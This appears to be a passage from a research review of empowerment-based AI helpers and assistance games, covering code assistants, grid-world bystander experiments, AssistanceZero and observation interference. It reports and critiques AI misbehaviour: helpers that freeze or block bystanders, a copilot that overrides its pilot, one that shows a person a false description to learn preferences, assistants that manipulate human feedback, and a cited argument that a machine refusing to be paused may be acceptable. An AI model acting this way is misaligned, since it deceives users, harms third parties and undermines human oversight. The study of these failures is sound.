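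The method cuts each finished program in the training data at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of each following token. The assistant then learns to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above 2^(−η), where the designer chooses η. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.24. With η at 0.32, the limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

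Writing predictable text gives a programmer little empowerment, meaning little influence over the program. Ellis and colleagues show that the entropy of a person's next token is an upper limit on that token's effective empowerment, and they estimate this entropy from the language model's probabilities. The method therefore trains the assistant to take over the steps in which the programmer has the least influence. It doesn't measure the programmer's later options or reward the assistant for increasing them.

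In tests with a simulated programmer on 554 problems, one assistant trained with Empower more than doubled the success rate of the strongest comparison assistant. The researchers also ran a study with 18 people, who each tried the trained assistant and an untrained one that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time:

| | Trained with Empower | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
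| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred the trained assistant. They accepted a larger share of its suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. This version used η = 4, which lowers the probability limit to 0.06 and allows much longer guesses than in the simulated tests. People may have preferred it simply because it interrupted and wrote less. In the simulated tests, Empower also beat assistants trained to give short suggestions of fixed or random length, but the human study had no such comparison.

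None of these measures covers whether people solved more problems or could program better afterwards. Beginners may need to practise writing the code that a language model can easily predict, so this kind of assistant could still deprive them of practice.

There is less work on training language-model assistants for empowerment than on measuring it. For example, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimated how much influence the models themselves had over their environment, as a guide to their capability.

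### What happens to a bystander?

A helper that widens one agent's options may narrow another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in 5×5 grids containing walls, movable boxes, an assisted agent, a bystander and a helper. The assisted agent and the bystander each plan a route to a goal, and each gets a new goal elsewhere when it arrives. Only the helper learns, since the other two follow fixed rules.

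The researchers add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later steps less weight, and compare the total under the trained helper with the total under a reference helper:

disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference helper − bystander's total with the trained helper

The bystander's disempowerment is its total empowerment with a helper that acts at random, minus its total empowerment with the trained helper. If the result is positive, the trained helper disempowers the bystander. For example, if the bystander's total is 60 bits with the random helper and 45 with the trained one, its disempowerment is 15 bits.

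This measure can detect a loss that a list of reachable states would miss. If a helper pushes the bystander to a different room every few minutes, the bystander still visits every room, but its own actions barely affect which room it is in.

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of helper abilities. In each layout, they trained one helper to maximise the assisted agent's empowerment and another to get it to its goal. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points:

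| What the helper can do | Rewarded for empowerment | Rewarded for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues call the second reward "goal inference", but this helper can observe the assisted agent's goal and doesn't need to infer it. Its column therefore shows roughly how a success reward affects a bystander. The two columns differ significantly only in the last two rows, where the helper is most capable.

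The 96 per cent arises because a bystander can delay the assisted agent by crossing its path, and freezing the bystander prevents this. The goal-directed helper's reward has no term for the bystander and no penalty for intervening, so even a slight gain in speed makes freezing worthwhile. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that this helper treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the goal.

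The other helper's reward is based on an estimate of the assisted agent's empowerment. To compute it, the program tries each of the assisted agent's possible actions, then simulates three steps in which everyone else moves at random. The researchers hypothesize that freezing the bystander raises this estimate less because the estimate already assumes the bystander moves at random, but they did not test this separately. If they are right, the empowerment helper avoids freezing the bystander partly because its model of the bystander is wrong. A more accurate model, in which the bystander heads for its goal and gets in the way, might give the helper more reason to freeze it.

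Some helpers rewarded for empowerment still did considerable damage. In the layouts with the most disempowerment, a helper that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it until the assisted agent came that way. A helper that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the assisted agent.

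In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the helper never moved the box that trapped it. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is a random helper, which would sometimes have moved the box. If the baseline were a helper that did nothing, the trained helper would have caused no loss. The choice of baseline may also affect the last row of the table. A random helper that can freeze the bystander will presumably do so sometimes, which lowers the standard the trained helper has to meet.

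The percentages are also hard to interpret because the definition counts any fall in empowerment, however small. If the researchers applied it as written, a helper that was equally likely to raise or lower the bystander's empowerment would score about 50 per cent. The figures between 43 and 61 per cent would then be weak evidence of systematic harm, but the 96 per cent would still be strong evidence. The layouts were also atypical, because the program that generated them put boxes around the assisted agent at the start so that it needed help.

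Yang and colleagues also proved a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Suppose the helper makes ten more moves that benefit the assisted agent at the bystander's expense than the reference would. If each reduces the bystander's future empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, together they reduce it by at least 2 bits. If everything else the helper does adds at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. The result is mostly arithmetic, but it shows why two helpers in the same layout can have opposite effects, depending on how often each makes such moves.

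### Counting the bystander's options too

One remedy is to include the bystander in the reward. Yang and colleagues trained a helper to maximise the sum of the assisted agent's empowerment and the bystander's. They used 110 new layouts in which an agent has to pick up a key before its goal counts. A helper that maximised only the assisted agent's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

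The assisted agent earned significantly less reward under the joint objective and the bystander earned significantly more, as one would expect if the helper had been increasing the assisted agent's options by reducing the bystander's. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much weight the bystander should get. Yang and colleagues weighted the two agents equally but did not claim that equal weights were correct.

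The weight given to a bystander's empowerment can determine what the helper does. Suppose one action adds 1 bit to the assisted agent's empowerment and takes 0.8 bits from the bystander's, while another adds 0.3 bits to the agent's and 0.2 to the bystander's. If the bystander's bits have weight w, the first action scores 1 − 0.8w and the second scores 0.3 + 0.2w, so the helper chooses the second when w is above 0.7. With ten bystanders, the designer needs ten weights, and the helper needs to know what actions each bystander can take.

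Two recent papers make everyone's options the main objective. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the machine estimates how well each person could achieve many possible goals, combines the results across people and over time, and tends to choose actions that increase the total. The 2025 paper acknowledges that such a machine might manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to be paused, or shift power from one person to another. It argues that these effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This argument depends on the aggregate measuring what matters, which a person who loses options to benefit others has an obvious reason to doubt.

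### When finishing closes options

Finishing a task often reduces what an agent can do next. A spacecraft in the air can still reach many places, but landing ends the game. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, their copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. In a hypothetical example, landing earns 100 points, and each step in the air earns an empowerment score of 50 multiplied by a weight c. Hovering for 1,000 steps then earns 50,000c, which, without discounting, exceeds the reward for landing when c is above 0.002.

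*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect in single agents, which can stay in a small area if it offers many states to switch between. People also choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple has fewer choices of holiday after having a child, and nobody wants an assistant that prevents people from having children to keep those choices open.

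Defenders reply that empowerment is meant to capture what people want in the long run, when their present goals may have changed. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that nearly everyone would like more health, wealth and future options, whatever their particular values. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite some theoretical support for this, a proof by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policies for most reward functions keep more options open. A designer can then combine a modest reward for options with a separate estimate of what the person wants now. The Lunar Lander results support this combination, since the best copilot used a small bonus, with c at 0.001. But the designer then needs to know something about the person's present goal, which the reward for options was supposed to make unnecessary.

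### How far ahead, and for whom?

A helper can obstruct the walker if its horizon, the number of steps ahead it counts, is too short. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, the apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor and the walker can reach it without help. A helper with a short horizon but a high discount factor blocked the entrance. From inside a dead end, the walker can reach few cells in a few steps, so keeping it out raised the count of reachable cells. A helper with a longer horizon stayed out of the way, because the walker had time to go in and come out again, and blocking the corridor would only have removed cells from the count.

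The same researchers tested the method of Du and colleagues on this grid and on the one with a door that only the helper can open, using horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The helper opened the door only with a horizon of 3 and avoided blocking the dead end only with a horizon of 1, so none of the three horizons worked in both grids.

A longer horizon also resolves some safety objections. A stair gate removes a route from a toddler, but a bad fall could remove far more options for years. Over a long enough horizon, the gate therefore increases the child's empowerment. This works only if the helper predicts that the child might fall. A helper that assumes everyone acts competently would conclude that a child at the top of the stairs can either come down safely or stay put, so it would open the gate.

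Every estimate depends on an assumption about how people act, for example that they move at random, imitate recorded players or pursue goals in a specified way. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* warns of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour. The helper could then report large gains in people's power without giving them anything they could use.

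Mutual information also does not depend on which action leads to which result. If a helper reversed a car's steering so that turning left took it right, the driver's actions would determine the car's path as completely as before, so the driver's empowerment would be unchanged under the original definition. However, the driver would probably crash. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives a related result in which relabelling leaves the total mutual information unchanged but reduces a decoder's success rate to zero.

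Rewarding a helper for widening a person's options may also fail to prevent the person from becoming dependent on it. Myers and colleagues measure the person's influence while the helper is present. Someone who can get a robot to fetch an object by pointing at it has a lot of influence by this measure, even if they can no longer fetch it themselves. In Woodward and colleagues' collecting task, the assisted agent's first step could determine which objects the helper collected for the rest of the episode, so a helper rewarded for empowerment might have encouraged the same delegation. To account for the lost ability, the designer would have to estimate the person's options with the helper switched off.

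## Does uncertainty about the other agent's goal solve the problem?

Unlike a helper rewarded for widening someone's options, a helper in an assistance game has to find out what the person wants. Helper and human receive the same reward, but at first only the human knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition of these games. It argued for machines that converge on the right purpose as they go along, rather than machines that are given a specific purpose.

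### A reward that only one player knows

An assistance game is a Markov game with an added parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Before play starts, chance selects θ and the first state from a probability distribution, called the prior, that the human and the helper both know. Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and earn the same reward, which depends on θ. The helper chooses its actions based on the history of states and actions, so everything it learns about θ comes from what the human does.

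Sharing a reward differs from copying someone's desires. A robot that sees a person looking for coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach, as an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind.

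If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 points on their own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

### Why an unsure helper waits

Suppose a helper can open one of two doors, A or B, and opening one locks the other. The walker gains 10 points if the helper opens the door they want and loses 10 if it opens the other. The helper believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the walker wants A. It can open a door now, or it can first watch the walker's next turn or ask which door they want. Watching and asking each delay the walker, which takes off 1 point. The walker turns towards the door they want 80 per cent of the time and answers questions truthfully.

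| What the helper does | Chance of the right door | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves both doors shut | | 0 |
| Opens A at once | 0.60 | 2 |
| Watches one turn, then opens a door | 0.80 | 5 |
| Asks, then opens a door | 1.00 | 9 |

In this calculation, the helper holds back even without an intervention penalty, because opening the wrong door hurts the walker and the helper shares the walker's reward. It stops holding back once it knows enough. If it can watch but not ask, it opens A at once when its belief in A is above 0.75. If it can ask, it opens A without asking only when that belief is above 0.95.

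If a helper can neither watch nor ask, a penalty λ of 5 under the threshold rule would also make it wait until its belief passed 0.75. But the same penalty would stop a helper that was certain of the goal from giving any help worth less than 5 points. With uncertainty, the helper holds back only help that might be wrong, and the designer doesn't have to choose a λ for each person.

Assistance games also seem to avoid a weakness of training on user approval, where a helper can gain by misleading the person who approves. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the helper's reward in an assistance game depends on the true goal, so a false impression of success earns nothing. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best helper reveals its own failures. The helper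 installs a program on a remote machine with logging off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the program is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the person doesn't run it. If the helper switches logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the pair earns half a point on average.

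The helper holds back only because it might do harm by mistake. If it could open both doors without harming anyone, it would do so immediately, however unsure it was of the goal. Once it knows the goal, it can take over. The helper largely did so in Woodward and colleagues' larger collecting task, which Laidlaw and colleagues count among the earlier assistance games.

### What the helper assumes about people

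The prior has to include the right goal. Suppose the walker wants a third door, C, which is near A but missing from the prior. The walker keeps turning towards A, and after three such turns the helper's belief in A is 0.99. The helper then opens A and locks B without asking, even though the walker wants C. Du and colleagues' goal-inferring helper failed in a similar way when its list of goals omitted the true one.

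A longer list would help only if the person's wishes have the form the list assumes. *The Specification Trap* (2025) credits assistance games with producing systems that defer to correction, but objects that these systems are uncertain only about which utility function a person has, never about whether the person has one. Someone may not rank two options at all, which is different from having a ranking the helper doesn't know. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from a version of the game in which a person's type consists of a utility function and random noise. Both players know how the utility functions and the noise are distributed, which is far more than a designer knows about a real user.

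The helper also needs a model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that each change in the helper's belief depends on the whole policy it assumes the human follows, because the helper has to know how likely each action would be under each goal. Suppose the walker in the two-door example is distracted and turns at random, while the helper still assumes that 80 per cent of turns are informative. The helper expects to earn 5 points by watching, but watching earns −1 on average, so the walker would have been better off with both doors shut. Some players in Aronson and Short's bubble game behaved much like this distracted walker once the program was steering for them.

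Assuming that people act perfectly isn't a safe default either. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human's demonstration to be. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between goals with the same best route. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games and drops the requirement that the human be rational, but the designer still has to supply some other model of the human.

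### A helper that builds houses

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, based on the game *Minecraft*. A person and an assistant build a house by placing and breaking blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, but only the person sees the plan. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 for each incorrect one. If the assistant assigns probability p to a certain block belonging in an empty cell, placing it there has an immediate expected reward of 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half.

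A standard reinforcement-learning method produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the shared reward was too noisy for it to learn which ones were right. The helper in *Smart Help* became too passive with an intervention penalty, but this result shows that a helper can become too passive without one. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by stopping the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

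The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and what counts as winning, but the assistant has no access to the house plan or the person's next move, so a neural network estimates the probability of each type of block in each cell and predicts the person's likely next action. The search uses these predictions to evaluate sequences of actions, averaging the reward over the houses the person might want.

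With a simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Best version of the standard method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The researchers then compared eight models of human behaviour, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. Simulated people trained only to maximise reward completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for real people. Simulated people trained only to imitate the recordings predicted individual actions well but completed only about 9 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 26 per cent. Assistants trained with the pure reward-maximisers did worst when tested with the other models, which supports the worry about assuming that people behave perfectly.

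In a study, sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a conventionally trained assistant, in varying orders. The conventional assistant had learned to predict building actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, then to imitate the expert from recorded sessions. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the conventional assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, 5 per cent level).

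This is good evidence that the method can work with real people when the goal is complicated. The comparison with conventional training is weaker evidence, because the conventional assistant had only nine expert sessions to imitate. It also went through only the first stage of the usual training for language-model assistants, without the later stage based on people's preferences between answers.

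The study did not count needless or unwanted actions by the assistant. Its survey asked whether people wanted the assistant to be less active, which measures their overall opinion rather than particular acts. The count of people's own actions includes their corrections of mistakes, but doesn't capture mistakes the assistant corrected itself. In the simulated tests, the assistant's share of the house could also hide errors, because it seems to be a net figure: some failed versions scored below zero.

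Laidlaw and colleagues describe one assistant that built the stone walls one block higher than the person wanted. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the correct height and helped to remove the rest. This is a good response to correction, but it came after the mistake. The reward didn't depend on who built the house, so the study can't show whether the assistant would leave work to someone who enjoyed building or wanted to practise.

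### When the best helper hides something

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons and colleagues studied what happens when they don't. They define an action as interfering with observation if it gives the human less information than another action that has the same effect on the world and earns the same immediate reward. They found three reasons for a helper that shares the human's reward to still choose such an action.

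First, the helper may know something it can't tell the person directly. Suppose someone asks for the available versions of a program, and only the helper knows which ones are compatible with the other software. The helper can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If two of the six available versions are compatible, a person choosing at random from the full list succeeds one time in three. Removing the four incompatible versions guarantees that the person succeeds.

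This seems benign. A person who knows how the helper shortens the list learns more from it than from the full one, since everything left on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the helper's policy as a whole doesn't withhold information in this sense, even if single actions do. If the helper can send unlimited messages, it doesn't need to hide anything. The researchers caution that real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

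The second reason is harder to defend. A person is choosing between two computers, both suited to general work. The helper will later choose a computer for them, so it wants to know whether they usually prefer machines built for graphics. It makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which the person picks. This can increase the shared reward overall, because a slightly worse choice now may lead to much better ones later. But the person has chosen based on a false description. The helper doesn't need to do this if it and the person can send each other messages, so a designer who wants to prevent it should make it easy for the helper to ask.

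The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a command has two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual lists the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting. Emmons and colleagues model people's choices with the same formula that De Peuter and Kaski used for advice, here with β = 1, so people choose wrongly more often when the options are closer in value. With the summary, the person compares the better setting's average value, 4, with 0 and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person compares 1 with 0 half the time and often chooses wrongly, which lowers the average to 3.86, so the helper shows the summary.

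The case for a short summary here depends on a difference of 0.07 and an assumed formula for mistakes, though most people would probably welcome one. A perfectly rational person would earn 4 with or without the summary. Someone who needed the exact values for a purpose that the game leaves out would be worse off with the summary, and the helper's reward wouldn't reflect the loss.

### Can the helper change the behaviour it learns from?

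A helper has less reason to leave people alone once it has learned what they want. In the two-door example, when the helper gives A a probability of 0.6, watching one turn adds 4 points to its expected reward, not counting the effect of the delay. Above 0.8, watching adds nothing, because the helper would open A whichever way the walker turned. An informal research summary, *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, argues that a learner will influence someone's behaviour whenever this is worth more than observing what they would have done.

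In its example, two people want different mixtures of two types of vaccine. Each has an assistant that makes vaccines and learns from what the people say they want. One assistant can poison the other assistant's human, whose silence then changes what the other assistant makes. The first assistant shares a reward with its own human and is uncertain about that reward, but this doesn't prevent it from harming the other person. Yang and colleagues' goal-directed helpers froze bystanders for much the same reason.

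The proposed remedy is to have each assistant assume that all people want similar things. The assistant then has a reason to let the other person speak, because that person's statements are evidence about what its own human wants. But the assumption may be false, and according to the summary, the benefit shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. A commenter adds that an assistant could learn from some people and manipulate the others when there are many around.

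Within a single pair, the standard game gives the helper no reward for changing the person's goal, because the reward always uses the value of θ fixed at the start. With a real person, nobody has a record of θ. If a helper persuades the walker to want the nearest room, the walker's later behaviour will make the nearest room look like the original goal. The same summary proves that in the extreme case, where a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes and doesn't care which person behaves in which way, an observer learns nothing about their preferences from their behaviour. Even the possibility of such manipulation is a problem if the observer can't rule it out.

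### Learning over many rounds

A helper that works with someone every day can learn how to interpret that person's actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for this case. In each of T rounds, the human observes something the helper can't, such as a new preference, and acts. The helper sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The performance measure is assistance regret, the amount by which the pair's total reward falls short of the total under the best pair of policies in hindsight.

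Their algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e of that best total, about 63 per cent, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks, but halving its bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant share a string of random numbers, the shortfall grows no faster than T^(1/2), and halving the bound on the average takes four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

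These guarantees are for the worst case, and typical results could be much better. The assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning methods, but the human also has to follow an algorithm, which few people will do. Regret counts only the shared reward, so a helper could have very low regret even if its user forgot how to do the task.

### What is left for a penalty to do?

Uncertainty about the goal can replace the part of an intervention penalty that guards against helping with the wrong thing. If the helper's prior and its model of the person are good, uncertainty works better than a fixed λ, because the helper stops holding back once it knows what to do. Uncertainty doesn't replace the part of the penalty that protects practice, autonomy or bystanders, because those matter just as much when the goal is certain.

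A designer can include some of these interests in θ. If interruptions annoy the user, the shared reward should subtract something for each one. This would look like an intervention penalty, except that the helper could learn its size from the user, so the designer wouldn't have to guess it.

The same approach can cover uncertainty about whether the user wants to learn. In the three-policy example, hinting beats takeover when later success has a weight above 0.6. Suppose the weight is 1 for a user who wants to learn and 0 for one who only wants the task done, and the helper thinks each is equally likely. If it can't ask, it acts on the average weight of 0.5, so it takes over and its expected reward is 1.20. If it can ask, it gives hints if the user wants to learn and takes over otherwise, which earns 1.25 on average. Asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 0.05.

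A robotic arm support would use this method if it asked its user whether they were doing therapy or eating lunch. But asking helps only because the designer thought to include the wish to learn as a possible goal, and because the helper has good estimates of how hints and taking over affect the user's later success. Those estimates still have to come from testing people without the helper.
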